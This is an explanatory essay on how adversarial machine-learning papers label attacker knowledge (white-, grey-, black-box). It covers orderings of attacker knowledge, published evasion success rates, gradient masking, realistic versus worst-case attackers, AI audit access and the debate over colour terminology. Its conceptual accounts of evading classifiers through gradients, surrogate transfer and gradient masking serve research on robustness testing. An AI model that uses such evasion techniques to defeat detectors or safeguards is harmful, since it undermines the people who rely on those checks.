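Rosenberg and colleagues use "white-box" for an attacker who knows the model but not necessarily the defence, so they added "transparent-box" for an attacker who knows both. Ramirez and colleagues, like Ge and colleagues, define a white-box attacker as one who also knows the defence, so under their definitions the two terms would mean the same thing. Readers therefore need to know how a paper defines "white-box" before they can understand "transparent-box".

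### The same words in AI audits

Outside auditors have adopted the labels to describe how much access a developer gives them. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Stephen Casper and colleagues, 2024) argues that auditors need more than the ability to send queries. It defines white-box access as access to a model's weights, internal activations and gradients, and the ability to fine-tune it. It puts training data, documentation and the developer's own test results in a separate category, "outside-the-box" access.

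An auditor can therefore have white-box access without seeing any training data, whereas NIST's white-box attacker has all of it. The labels also describe what an opponent is assumed to know in security, but what a cooperating developer permits in an audit. A developer could let auditors run any calculation on a model's weights through a controlled interface, which would allow white-box tests without giving the auditors a copy of the weights.

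### Two black-box results that cannot be compared

The spammer in the earlier example does not know the four-word filter's words and has a list of 500 office words, of which only "meeting" works by itself. Without test messages, a word picked at random has a 1 in 500 chance of working. A spammer who can send test messages can try the words one by one and will always find "meeting", after about 250 messages on average.

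Now suppose that a rival company sells a filter that any of ten words on the list would defeat. Both spammers are black-box under common definitions, but they get very different results:

| | One random word, no test messages | Unlimited test messages |
|---|---|---|
| Four-word filter | 0.2% success | 100% success, after about 250 messages |
| Rival filter | 2% success | 100% success, after about 46 messages |

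The rival filter is weaker against both spammers. But if one team tests the rival filter without queries and another tests the four-word filter with queries, they will publish "black-box success rates" of 2% for the rival filter and 100% for the four-word filter. A buyer who compares those numbers will choose the worse filter.

In *SoK: Pitfalls in Evaluating Black-Box Attacks*, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) sorted 164 black-box attacks on image classifiers by whether the attacker can query the target, what the target's answers contain, and the quality and quantity of the attacker's own data. They found that some papers had unfairly compared a new attack with older ones that had fewer resources. When they gave one of the older attacks the same resources as the newer one, by adding surrogate models, the newer attack no longer performed better.

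A published success rate depends on how much researchers have studied a setting as well as on what the attacker knows. Some services return scores for only the few most likely classes. Suya and colleagues built the best attack so far for that setting, but it still did worse than existing attacks that use only the label. An attacker who sees the top scores also sees the label and could ignore the scores, so the extra information cannot be a disadvantage, but researchers had studied the label-only setting much more.

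Black-box attackers also differ in effort. Goodfellow compared two who both use surrogates. One trains a surrogate on separate data and relies partly on luck for the attack to transfer. The other trains it on the target's answers and can improve the odds by sending more queries. But even without queries, an attacker can do better by using several surrogates at once. In a 2016 experiment that Goodfellow cites, Liu and colleagues prepared images to fool four networks together and then showed them to a fifth. The fifth classified 0% to 6% of the images correctly, depending on which network they held back.

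### Whether stating the assumptions is enough

A defender of the labels could reply that they do no harm as long as each paper states its assumptions. *Adversarial Attacks against Windows PE Malware Detection*, for example, accepts that "grey-box" covers a wide range and asks authors to state what the attacker does and does not know about the model and the training data.

The fifteen papers in the table of definitions offer a rough check. A definition passes if a reader can tell which components a partly informed attacker has and what the target's answers contain, without having to interpret words like "may" or "for example". Three papers pass:

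- Chakraborty and colleagues state the data and query access of each kind of black-box attacker, although they apply the categories inconsistently.
- Ge and colleagues list everything their translucent-box attacker knows.
- Rosenberg and colleagues set a default for grey-box attacks, which is that the attacker knows the features and has no access to the training set, and they note any exceptions in their tables.

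Wei and colleagues come close to passing because they specify exactly which images the attacker sees, but they do not say whether the attacker has any training data. Even the papers that pass have gaps. For example, Rosenberg and colleagues do not mention the weights in their definition of white-box.

This check is harsh on surveys, because their categories have to be broad enough to cover other people's work. Eleven of the fifteen papers are surveys. Papers that present a single attack often give the details outside the definition. For instance, Li and colleagues state that their method takes no information from the target and prepares its prompts on a surrogate.

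There is also some evidence that individual papers describe their threat models clearly. Hossain and colleagues rated 85 papers on agent security and gave them an average of 4.1 out of 5 for the clarity of their threat models, higher than for experimental rigour (3.8), reproducibility (3.5) or real-world applicability (2.9). One reviewer did most of the coding, so the exact scores are somewhat uncertain.

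The reply therefore holds fairly well for someone who reads one paper carefully, but less well for someone who compares papers, because comparisons often keep the label and drop the details. Jain and colleagues report that 36 of the 65 works they analysed operate under black-box assumptions. That total includes both attacks that query the target and attacks that only transfer to it, so a reader who wants to know how many would work without queries has to go back to the 36 papers. Suya and colleagues sorted 164 attacks by their assumptions, so the information was available, but the researchers who made the unfair comparisons had not used it.

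## Can attackers be ranked by what they know?

Many authors place attackers on a single scale. *TabAttackBench* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on models for tabular data, describes a range from "full transparency" for white-box attackers to "complete opacity" for black-box ones, and calls white-box attacks the most severe threat. *Divided We Fall* calls white-box attackers the most effective and puts grey-box knowledge between the extremes. If attackers did form such a scale, a reader could tell which of any two was more dangerous.

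One attacker can be ranked above another if they have everything the other has and something more. A spammer who has the four-word filter's word list and weights outranks one who has only the word list. Two spammers cannot be ranked this way if one has a copy of the filter's training messages but no way to send test messages, while the other has an account on the mail server but has never seen a training message. Which of them is more dangerous depends on the operator, who could weaken the first by retraining the filter on different mail and the second by closing the account.

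### Comparing attackers by what they can work out

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also worked out when one of their grades of knowledge outranks another. They start from an "information extraction oracle", an imaginary machine that answers an attacker's questions with one kind of information. For an attacker who has the parameters, the oracle returns all of them whatever the question. For an attacker with query access, it returns the model's scores, or only its label, for each input, and may keep count of the queries left. NIST lists query access among an attacker's capabilities, but treating it as a source of information makes it possible to compare an attacker who has stolen the model file with one who queries the model through a customer account.

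One oracle dominates another if its answers make the other's answers redundant. The definition has four main rules:

- An exact answer dominates a list of possibilities that contains it. Knowing that the filter is linear dominates knowing that it is either linear or a decision tree.
- A short list dominates a longer list that contains all of it.
- One answer dominates another if the attacker can compute the second from the first in a reasonable time (formally, in polynomial time). Scores dominate labels, because the label is simply the class with the highest score.
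- If an attacker has several pieces of information, they dominate another attacker's pieces when each of the other attacker's pieces is dominated by at least one of them.

Given two oracles, it is possible that neither dominates the other. Mathematicians call an order that allows this a partial order. In ancestry, for example, a grandmother comes before her granddaughter, but neither of two sisters comes before the other.

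Fenaux and Kerschbaum apply the rules separately to four categories of information:

| Category | What dominates what | Two items that cannot be ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Model | parameters over scores plus architecture; scores over labels; the exact architecture over a list of candidates | scores, and the architecture |
| Data | a larger combination of datasets over any part of it | the training data, and other data from the same distribution |
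| Training | the full procedure over any single fact about it | the loss, and the optimiser |
| Defence | method and settings over the method alone; the method over a list of possible methods | none |

Only the defence category forms a single scale. The order depends on what an attacker can work out from each piece of knowledge, which may differ from how useful it is, and the data category shows this most clearly. An attacker could usually train a better surrogate model on the real training data than on a fresh sample from the same source. The training data still does not dominate the fresh sample, because nobody can compute one set of emails from another.

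In the model category, parameters dominate scores because someone who has the parameters can calculate the score of any input, and so gains nothing from an oracle that returns scores. Fenaux and Kerschbaum concede that enough scores reveal all the parameters of a linear model, as they did for the four-word filter. For a non-linear model, however, infinitely many sets of parameters may fit any finite number of scores. Parameters therefore rank strictly above scores in general, but not for some simple models.

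The proof also covers only the model itself. If the mail server has a spelling corrector, a spammer with an account can try "pr1ze", see the message blocked and add "meeting" instead. A spammer who has the weights but no account cannot find out that the misspelling fails. The weights dominate the filter's scores but not the whole mail server's answers, so these two spammers cannot be ranked either.

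The fourth rule, read literally, also misses some knowledge, because it compares pieces of information one at a time and some knowledge follows only from two pieces together. In the straight-line model with three training examples, an attacker who had the examples and the objective could calculate both parameters, but could not do so from either alone. The rule therefore does not rank that attacker above someone who has only the parameters, although it should.

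Attackers can also change their ranking by trading information. In *Colluding Adversaries in Machine Learning Pipelines*, Duddu, He and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who sends a model many queries to find one input that it gets wrong, and would normally throw the other answers away. A second attacker could use those answers to train a surrogate, so the two have a reason to share costs or do business. The researchers tested five kinds of collusion that earlier work had not explored, and confirmed all five. In the spam example, the spammer with the training messages and the one with the account cannot be ranked against each other, but together they outrank either one alone.

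### A "black-box" attacker with the training data

Fenaux and Kerschbaum tried out their categories on a standard attack called projected gradient descent, or PGD. The attacker starts with an ordinary image, calculates which way to shift each pixel to increase the model's loss, and shifts every pixel a small step in that direction. If the total change exceeds the allowed size ε, the attacker trims it back. One step is:

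new image = trim(image + α × sign of the loss's slope at each pixel)

Here α is the step size, and the attacker repeats the step many times. The attacker needs a model's parameters to calculate the slope, but they can come from a surrogate model.

Madry and colleagues had used PGD to test a defence called adversarial training, in which the developer trains the model on images altered to fool it. They reported two attacks as white-box and three as black-box. Fenaux and Kerschbaum filled in what each attacker knew:

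| Where the attacker calculates the slope | Original label | Model | Data | Training | Defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the target, using the training loss | white-box | parameters | none | the loss | full |
| the target, using another loss | white-box | parameters | none | none | full |
| a separately trained copy | black-box | scores and architecture | training data | full procedure | full |
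| a copy trained without the defence | black-box | scores and architecture | training data | full procedure | none |
| a model of another architecture | black-box | candidate architectures | training data | full procedure | full |

All three "black-box" attackers have the complete training data and the original training program, and two of them also have the exact architecture. The only important thing they lack is the result of one particular training run. An outsider probing a company's service would have almost none of this. (The scores in the table are a little odd, since an attacker who prepares images on a separately trained copy does not need to query the target.)

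In the table, the attackers who have the parameters outrank the others in the model category, but they have no training data, while the others have all of it. So none of the six possible pairs of a "white-box" and a "black-box" attacker can be ranked, even though the labels imply that all six can.

Evasion does not depend on the training data, so having the model's parameters is normally a bigger advantage than having the data and the training program. Attackers with the data and the program might well be better placed to poison the next version of the model.

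### Success rates in published attacks

Fenaux and Kerschbaum also asked whether attackers who know more succeed more often. They gathered 83 papers, mostly from 2022 or later, and narrowed them to twenty by quality and relevance. They then compared the twenty papers' published results on two standard image collections, ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

On ImageNet models with no defence, an attack that used only labels succeeded 99.49% of the time, and one that used scores succeeded 98.5% of the time. Attacks that used the parameters had success rates from 95.56% to 100%. The 95.56% looks like a misprint, because a more detailed table lists 98.56% for the same attack, and only that figure fits the score calculated from it. If it is a misprint, the range starts at 97.1%. Attacks that relied on transfer had success rates from 19.14% to 93.48%.

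Four of the attacks, known by the abbreviations BIA, ATA, LGV and SSAH, appear both with and without the target's parameters:

| Attack | With the parameters | By transfer |
|---|---|---|
| BIA | 97.82% | 93.48% |
| ATA | 100% | 79.65% |
| LGV | 97.1% | 72.4% |
| SSAH | 98.56% | 19.14% |

All four did better with the parameters, as the order would predict. The advantage varies from about 4 to 79 percentage points. Fenaux and Kerschbaum conclude from results like BIA's that attacking by transfer may be easier than researchers had thought, provided the attacker has the training data and the training procedure. They add that most of these papers assume the attacker has the training procedure but do not list it among the things the attacker knows.

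The label-only result does not fit the order, in which parameters rank above labels. The attack that used only labels did better than most of those that used the parameters. An attacker who has the parameters could run the same label-only attack on their own copy of the model and get the same 99.49%, so the lower figures are not the limit of what such an attacker could achieve under the same rules.

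Part of the explanation is that the attacks had different limits on how much they could change an image. In Fenaux and Kerschbaum's formal description, an attacker wins only if the model gets the altered image wrong and a "distinguisher" fails to notice the alteration. The distinguisher stands for a human observer, and in practice researchers replace it with a limit on the size of the change. BIA could change every pixel by up to 10/256 of the full range, SSAH could change every pixel by up to 8/256, and ATA could change 1,024 pixels by any amount. LGV's transfer results had no stated limit. The label-only attack used the overall distance between the original and altered images instead.

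The target models also differed. LGV's transfer attack succeeded 89.6% of the time on one network and 45.4% on another, even though the attacker had the same kind of knowledge in both cases. ATA's perfect result when the attacker had the parameters came from a different family of networks than its transfer results, and SSAH's 19.14% came from a single network.

#### A score that allows for the model's own mistakes

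A plain success rate flatters attacks on bad models. If a classifier gets 40% of ordinary images wrong, an "attack" that changes nothing already succeeds 40% of the time. Fenaux and Kerschbaum therefore propose a relative score:

score = (attack success rate)² − (error rate on unaltered images)²

For LGV with the parameters, the success rate was 97.1% and the error rate about 24.1%, so the score is 0.943 − 0.058 = 0.885. Scores run from −1 to 1, and a negative score means the altered images fooled the model less often than ordinary ones did.

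If two attacks have the same success rate, the one whose target made fewer mistakes before the attack rightly scores higher. But the score does not remove the bias completely. An attack that raises a model's error rate from 10% to 30% scores 0.09 − 0.01 = 0.08, while one that raises it from 50% to 70% scores 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24. Both add 20 percentage points, but the attack on the worse model scores three times as much. Several papers also did not report the error rate on unaltered images, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum had to take it from other papers that used the same architecture.

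#### Same knowledge, different results

The comparisons on defended CIFAR-10 models are more informative, because three attacks that used the parameters had the same target, a network protected by a form of adversarial training. The network misclassified 15.08% of unaltered images. SSAH raised the error rate to 21.32%, A³ to 46.99% and ACG to 47.18%. SSAH did far worse than ACG even though it had extra data from the same distribution as the training data and ACG had none. A³ and ACG did know which loss the developer had used in training, but Fenaux and Kerschbaum doubt that this explains the gap between A³ and SSAH. They think it more likely that SSAH makes poor use of the information it has.

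Against defended models, a transfer attack seemed to succeed about as often on average as attacks that use the model's parameters, but the averages come from different sets of networks. Fenaux and Kerschbaum list the transfer attack's average success rate as 47.52%, though the five results in their table average 42.52%. A³ and ACG, which use the parameters, averaged 42.13% and 41.70%. On the one network in the transfer attack's set that had standard adversarial training, the transfer attack's success rate was only 21.6%.

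Suya and colleagues criticised two earlier surveys for drawing conclusions from results obtained in incompatible settings. The same objection applies to the figures Fenaux and Kerschbaum later published, and they partly acknowledge this by calling some of the comparisons unreliable or unfair. Nobody seems to have rerun the attacks from their twenty papers under common conditions.

Suya and colleagues did run some attacks under common conditions, and in those tests attackers who knew more succeeded more often, as expected. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the best label-only attack succeeded 20% of the time, while attacks that saw all the scores almost always succeeded. These attacks had to produce one particular wrong answer, which is harder than producing any wrong answer, so success rates could differ more. When most attacks succeed nearly every time, as they do on undefended ImageNet models,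 success rates cannot show much about how far knowledge helps an attacker.

Attackers with the same resources also got very different results. Given the same surrogate models as a newer attack, an older one averaged 117 queries and always succeeded, while the newer one averaged 1,242 and succeeded 97.7% of the time. In another test, a transfer attack's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% just by running for longer.

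### Does passing the hardest test cover weaker attackers?

A company that tests its spam filter against an attacker who has the weights would like to conclude that the filter is also safe from attackers without them. Carlini and colleagues endorse this inference, writing that a white-box evaluation "implies robustness to black-box adversaries, but not the other way around".

One of two arguments for this approach is Kerckhoffs's principle, from 1883, which gives the reason for choosing such a strong attacker. Strictly, the principle supports assuming only that the attacker knows how the defence works. Extending it to the weights means assuming that they, too, cannot be relied on to stay secret.

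The other argument explains why a pass should carry over to weaker attackers. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argues that a more powerful attacker can always mimic a weaker one. Anyone who has the weights can ignore them, train a surrogate and attack by transfer. So if every attack open to the informed attacker would fail, so would every attack open to a less informed one.

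The trouble is that no experiment tests everything an attacker could do. It tests the attacks that somebody thought of and ran.

#### Gradient masking

Many attacks that use the parameters follow the slope, or gradient, of the model's loss. A defence can make this slope useless without making the model any harder to fool, which researchers call gradient masking. A small example shows how. Suppose that a different spam filter counts promotional words per hundred words of text and blocks any message with a score above 0:

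score = promotional words per hundred − 4

A message with a rate of 5.2 scores 1.2, and the filter blocks it. The slope is 1, so an attacker who has the formula can see at once that lowering the rate will lower the score.

Now the operator tries to defend the filter by rounding the score to the nearest whole number. The message scores 1, and it would still score 1 at a rate of 5.1 or 5.3, so the slope is zero. An attack that follows the slope stays where it started. The operator reports that the filter has withstood an attacker with full knowledge.

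A second spammer doesn't have the formula and trains a surrogate on similar mail:

surrogate score = 0.9 × promotional words per hundred − 3.5

The surrogate's slope is 0.9, so the spammer dilutes the message until its rate is 3. The message then scores −0.8 on the surrogate and −1 on the real filter. It gets through, so the less informed attacker has succeeded where the better informed one failed.

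The rounding protected the filter against only one method. The first spammer could have noticed the rounding, removed it from their own copy of the formula and followed the original slope. They could also have tried a rate of 3 to see what happened.

Real defences have failed in the same way. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine defences accepted that year at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. They developed techniques for three kinds of masked gradient and circumvented seven of the nine defences. Across this paper and two earlier ones, Gilmer and colleagues counted eighteen defences that had proved weaker than their designers reported.

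Gilmer and colleagues use the term "hardness inversion" for cases where a defence appears to hold up better against a stronger attacker than against a weaker one. This is a sign of a faulty test, because the stronger attacker could have copied whatever the weaker one did. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend that anyone testing a defence also run attacks that do not need the gradient, including one that uses only labels, and a transfer attack from a surrogate as similar to the target as possible. If one of these works better than the gradient attack, the gradients are probably masked.

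Attacks that don't use gradients can also fail, and according to Carlini and colleagues, the most common cause in 2019 was randomness in the model. An attacker who compares the model's answers to two slightly different inputs cannot easily tell whether the input or the randomness changed the answer. A tester who ran only these attacks could be misled, just as the operator of the rounding filter was.

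#### Knowledge and the attack tried

The disagreement goes away once the attacker's knowledge is kept apart from the particular attack. Two statements are true of any pair of attackers in which one outranks the other, as long as they have the same goal and can make the same changes:

best possible success with more knowledge ≥ best possible success with less

success measured in a test ≤ best possible success with the same knowledge

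Together, they leave open whether the informed attacker's measured success is above or below what the less informed attacker could achieve. In the rounding example, the spammer with the formula could have got a message delivered, but the test measured zero success because it used only one method.

So a test covers weaker attackers if its informed attacker can also use their methods. The results should then be combined image by image. Suppose a gradient attack fools a model on images 1 to 30 out of 100, and a transfer attack fools it on images 21 to 60. Reported separately, the success rates are 30% and 40%. But an attacker who has the parameters can check each altered image on their own copy of the model before using it, so they would succeed on 60 images. Carlini and colleagues recommend counting this way.

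Some defences come with a mathematical proof that no change smaller than a given size will alter the model's answer for a particular input. The proof holds even for attacks nobody has tried, whatever the attacker knows. Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs where they are available, but point out that these cover only the inputs someone has checked. They add that the best defences without proofs often appeared to withstand much larger changes.

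Even a thorough test that gives the attacker full knowledge usually reports an average over ordinary images, which can hide weak spots. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, tried to find these weak spots. They picked training images that seemed to lie close to the boundary between two classes, gave them the wrong label and trained the model with its usual defence. They then looked for small changes to these images that would make the model give the correct label. On CIFAR-10, with 1% of the training images relabelled and a network that used adversarial training, a standard attack succeeded 36.82% of the time, while the search restored the correct label for the relabelled images 91.10% of the time.

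The two percentages measure different things, because the ordinary attack turns correct answers into wrong ones, while the audit undoes a mistake that the researchers had deliberately taught the model. Real attackers in this setting also could not change the training labels. Still, the result shows that a defence can be much weaker around some inputs than it is on average, and that two testers with identical access can reach very different conclusions about it. Most papers use "worst case" to mean the best-informed attacker rather than the most vulnerable input, though the most vulnerable input is what matters to a spammer who can choose which of a hundred advertisements to send.

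### Worst-case testing and realistic attackers

Most attackers will never have a target's parameters, and some researchers think the field spends too much effort on those who do. Carlini and colleagues give three reasons for worst-case tests. The first is security, since someone may try to cause harm if they stand to gain from it. The second is that these tests can reveal rare faults. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, but a determined attacker looking for it may find it. The third is scientific. People and models reach similar accuracy on many tasks but differ enormously in how easily small changes fool them, so robustness measures something accuracy does not.

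The last two reasons apply even if no such attacker exists. A car maker may use a vision system's parameters to find out how badly the system can fail, even if no criminal will ever see those parameters.

Gilmer and colleagues accept that there are reasons unrelated to security to study small changes to images, but they object when papers claim to improve security without describing a plausible attacker. They reviewed well over fifty papers on defences, and nearly all assumed an attacker who receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. They looked for a real product or service in which an attacker would have to make changes too small to notice, and found no compelling example.

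Their best-known example is the stop sign. Researchers had often justified their work by describing an attacker who subtly alters a sign so that a self-driving car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues reply that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works on every model. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because they also blow over in the wind. People who illegally stream boxing matches already get past copyright detectors by cropping the picture or filming a television screen. Their viewers accept the poorer picture and may even prefer it to paying for the match.

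This criticism is mainly about what the attacker can do, which a ranking by knowledge leaves out. The attacker in the standard test knows everything but is allowed only tiny changes to the input, while the pirate knows almost nothing but can change the picture in any way that leaves the match watchable. A realistic attacker such as the pirate is therefore not simply a weaker version of the worst-case one, and a defence that passes the standard test can still fail against a pirate who crops the picture.

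*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) makes the best-known case against gradient attacks as a practical threat. Apruzzese and colleagues said when presenting the paper that it grew out of a research seminar, which opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning in practice. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), this collaboration between industry and academia could not identify anyone who had calculated gradients to carry out a real attack. Suya and colleagues conclude from the 2022 paper that attackers prefer methods that take little effort and are easy to automate, and that they care about the total effort an attack requires.

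The most specific version of this argument comes from work on network intrusion detection, which looks for malicious traffic. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) points out that outsiders normally cannot obtain a detector's gradients, and that such detectors are not designed to answer outsiders' queries. Many of the features a detector uses also depend on one another, so an attacker cannot change one freely. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes made blindly, and that resource-intensive defences against gradient attacks bring little benefit here.

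The absence of known cases is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a mail provider sees the message that got through but not how it was calculated, and criminals rarely publish their methods. The claim also depends on the system. An attacker can download an open-weight model's parameters and calculate gradients on an ordinary computer, without facing any of the obstacles that protect an intrusion detector.

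An attacker who can run enough trials may not need gradients, though gradients make the search for a working attack more efficient. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) uses gradients to decide which parts of a file to change. In response to the objection that real attackers would not do this, it describes an attacker who follows nearly the same procedure but picks the changes at random and keeps whichever works best.

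The two sides disagree less than their slogans suggest. Carlini and colleagues say that testing a particular spam filter, whose attackers cannot access the model, should look very different from testing the worst-case behaviour of a self-driving car. They also ask anyone who claims to improve security to model a realistic attacker. Goodfellow, who wrote the "Fifty Shades of Gray Box Attacks" slide, co-wrote both the Carlini paper and the Gilmer paper.

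How long a defender can count on an attacker's ignorance remains in dispute. An operator who can retrain a spam filter every week and watches for suspicious test messages has good reason to spend most of the testing budget on what spammers do. A developer about to publish a model's weights does not have that justification, because every attacker will then be able to get the weights and the developer cannot take them back.

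## The arguments for and against the colour words

Critics of the colour words make two independent objections. The first is that pairs of words that make white good and black bad reinforce racial bias, and that "white-box" and "black-box" are such a pair. The second is that a colour does not tell a newcomer what an attacker knows. A third complaint is that the colour words are defined inconsistently, but authors could use any other words just as inconsistently.

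### Do the box terms make white good and black bad?

The social argument has three steps:

1. Word pairs in which white means good and black means bad reinforce racial bias.
2. "White-box" and "black-box" are such a pair.
3. Researchers should therefore stop using them.

Most of the public debate has been about other words. A whitelist names the people, programs or addresses that a system lets through, and a blacklist names those it blocks. A white hat is an ethical hacker, and a black hat is a malicious one. A simple way to test the second step is to put "good" and "bad" in place of the colours:

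| Pair | What the colours distinguish | With "good" and "bad" instead |
|---|---|---|
| whitelist, blacklist | allowed and blocked | "good list" and "bad list" keep roughly the same meaning |
| white hat, black hat | ethical and malicious | "good hacker" and "bad hacker" keep the meaning |
| white-box, black-box | known and unknown internals | "good-box attack" and "bad-box attack" mean nothing |

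The Inclusive Naming Initiative, a project in which technology companies and communities review technical vocabulary, makes the same distinction. Its *Word List* recommends replacing the hat terms immediately, because black there indicates malevolence and white indicates ethical behaviour. Its *No Change Recommended* list advises keeping "blackbox" and "whitebox", on the grounds that the words refer to opacity and transparency and do not depend on a contrast between good and bad. The initiative credits the same IBM working group for both recommendations.

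Hat colour and box colour also vary independently. A bank that hires a penetration tester but withholds all documentation gets a black-box test from a white hat. If an employee sells the bank's source code to thieves, the thieves are black hats with white-box access, and they worry the bank more than the tester does.

The objection is stronger when "black box" is a complaint. People who call an AI system a black box often mean that nobody can explain its answers and that somebody should be able to. Auditors with only black-box access usually want more. But they dislike the opacity, and not everyone does. The operator of a spam filter, for example, is glad that it is a black box to spammers. In "blacklist", by contrast, the word "black" expresses the disapproval, because a list is not bad in itself.

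Defenders of the box terms cannot rely on history, even though the name probably became popular because of the black-speckled cases of wartime radar equipment. In July 2020 David Kleidermacher, a vice president of engineering at Google, withdrew from speaking at the Black Hat security conference and asked security professionals to stop using the hat terms. Digital Trends' *Infosec community debates changing 'Black Hat' terminology* (2020) recounts that many replied that the hats come from Western films, in which the hero wears white and the villain black. Kleidermacher had already said that the origin did not matter, because the words link black with bad and white with good today. The same answer would apply to the radar cases. It does not defeat the Inclusive Naming Initiative's argument, which concerns what the box terms mean now.

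Even strong critics of colour metaphors allow for this distinction. In *Terminology, Power, and Inclusive Language in Internet-Drafts and RFCs*, Knodel and ten Oever (2022) object to white and black as symbols of good and evil, but they treat scientific uses related to light separately, noting that black holes are black because light cannot escape them. They do not discuss the box terms, but "black box" is closer to "black hole" than to "blacklist" because it describes a box that nobody can see into.

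### Organisations that replaced the box terms anyway

CompTIA, which runs certification exams for IT workers, replaced all three box terms in 2020. JDMurray posted the new terms from a slide in a webinar for instructors in *New "inclusive" terminology on CompTIA exams*, a thread on a forum for exam candidates. The professional association Women in CyberSecurity followed in 2022 with *Inclusive Language*, a list by its Racial Equity Committee.

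Several universities also objected to "black box" in guides for their IT staff. The December 2022 version of Stanford University's *Elimination of Harmful Language Initiative* says the term "assigns negative connotations to the color black". FIRE, a US free-speech group, reports in *Rethinking Stanford's approach to eliminating 'harmful' language* that Stanford closed the site to the public after the list spread on social media. Temple University's *Inclusive Language in IT* and the University of Pittsburgh's *Inclusive Tech Language* offer their own replacements.

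| Organisation | Old term | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| CompTIA | white box, grey box, black box | known, partially known and unknown environments |
| WiCyS | whitebox testing, blackbox testing | open testing, closed testing |
| Stanford University | blackbox | hidden, mystery box, opaque box or flight recorder |
| Temple University | blackbox | closed box or mystery box |
| University of Pittsburgh | black box | functional testing or acceptance testing |
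| Inclusive Naming Initiative | blackbox, whitebox | no change |

These organisations and the Inclusive Naming Initiative judge words differently. The initiative goes by what a word means, while CompTIA, by JDMurray's account, wanted to remove words that people can perceive in a racist or sexist context. By that standard, a word can be objectionable even if the people who object have misunderstood it.

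INCITS, the committee that sets US information technology standards, tried to combine the two approaches. Under its guidelines (INCITS, 2021), a term should be kept only if there is consensus that it has no negative connotations. The author's good intentions and the term's long use are not enough to justify keeping it. The box terms would fail this test, because several organisations object to them. But in its examples, INCITS objects to "black" only where it means bad or forbidden, and it accepts the word in other contexts. Both sides could therefore cite the guidelines.

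Judging words by how people perceive them has a clear advantage, because a reader who finds a term unwelcoming will not feel better if a dictionary supports the author. But it is hard to know where to stop. The WiCyS list also replaces "white board" with "collaboration board" and "blackout" with "power failure", and Stanford's list discourages "red team", the usual name for a group that attacks its own organisation's systems as a test. The Inclusive Naming Initiative reviewed "blackout" and "red team" and recommended no change to either. If perception is the standard, the number of readers who object to a word matters a great deal, but the WiCyS list, for example, gives only the old words and their replacements, not how many readers object.

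"Grey-box" is a harder case for either approach, because nobody associates grey with good or evil. In *Graybox*, letthemeatgrass (2021) asked the Inclusive Naming Initiative's mailing list about the word on 9 June, after an employee at the writer's company had suggested banning it. The writer did not want to ban it merely because it falls between "white-box" and "black-box".

The first reply, from Michele Marques, asked what the term meant. Matthew Schnoor of Intel suggested "partial-visibility" or "partially-transparent", to match "opaque" and "transparent" for the other two terms. Stephen Augustus of Cisco agreed and passed on a suggestion from another discussion that "behavioral testing" could replace "black box testing". He then asked how others would describe having partial knowledge of a system. Nobody answered, and the thread ended without a decision after less than forty minutes.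 Nobody argued that "graybox" was offensive in itself. The case for replacing it depends entirely on the other two terms, because "grey" would no longer make sense as a label if "black" and "white" were dropped.

### Evidence that colour words do harm

The first step of the social argument is a causal claim, but its advocates support it mainly with reasoning and testimony. Knodel and ten Oever refer to the "bad is black effect", the association of white with good and black with evil, but describe no experiment and give no figures. Even if the association exists, people could have learned it from fairy tales and films, and technical vocabulary might add nothing to it.

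A column in Communications of the ACM, written for the ACM's diversity council, describes research on language and thought. In one study, people see a man bump into a table, and a vase falls and breaks. English speakers would probably say "he broke the vase", while Spanish speakers would more likely say that the vase broke. English speakers are also more likely to remember who broke it, and to blame and punish the man. The column gives no numbers. The study suggests that habits of phrasing can affect memory and blame, although speakers of different languages may also differ in other ways. It concerns how people describe accidents, so it provides little evidence on whether a colour in a technical term changes anyone's view of a racial group.

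The most direct evidence on technical vocabulary concerns "master" and "slave", which engineers have used for a controlling device and the devices it controls. Knodel and ten Oever report that the metaphor discouraged students whom the researcher Ron Eglash interviewed. This harm is distinct from prejudice, since a term can put people off a profession without making anyone else more prejudiced. Unlike the colour words, "slave" names a person whom someone else owns, so a reader can see the problem without making any association.

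Miller, Alderman and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance for NIST Staff on Using Inclusive Language in Documentary Standards*, cite a McKinsey survey in which employees who felt more included were nearly three times as likely to feel excited by and committed to their organisations. This evidence concerns belonging in general and does not separate the effect of wording from that of pay, colleagues or management. People who like their jobs may also feel more included as a result.

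None of these three publications cites a test of the box terms, though a direct test would not be hard to run. Researchers could give similar groups of students the same account of an attack, with the colour labels in one version and plain descriptions in the other, then measure how welcome the students felt in the field and how well they understood what the attacker knew.

### What happened to the policies between 2020 and 2026

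The official changes in security began in spring 2020, when the UK's National Cyber Security Centre replaced "whitelist" and "blacklist" on its website with "allow list" and "deny list". Miller (2022), a NIST librarian, reports in the slides *Inclusive Language in NIST Technical Series Publications* that people began emailing NIST in May 2020 about harmful language in its technical publications. The library responded with a table of words to avoid and their alternatives. In January 2021 it replaced the table with sentences from old NIST publications, because the same word can be harmful in one context and harmless in another.

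One of these sentences uses "black box" in almost the same sense as security researchers do. Its author calls a wireless network a black box because the test method assumes no knowledge of the network's details. Miller comments in the slides that the sentence contains "no implied negativity or inequity", and adds that an author could choose a more precise term, such as "opaque box".

In April 2021 NIST published the guidance by Miller, Alderman and colleagues as NISTIR 8366. It advised staff to avoid terms that use "black" for something bad and "white" for something positive or less harmful, such as "blacklist", "blackmail" and "white lie". Its examples did not include the box terms, and the guidance was optional.

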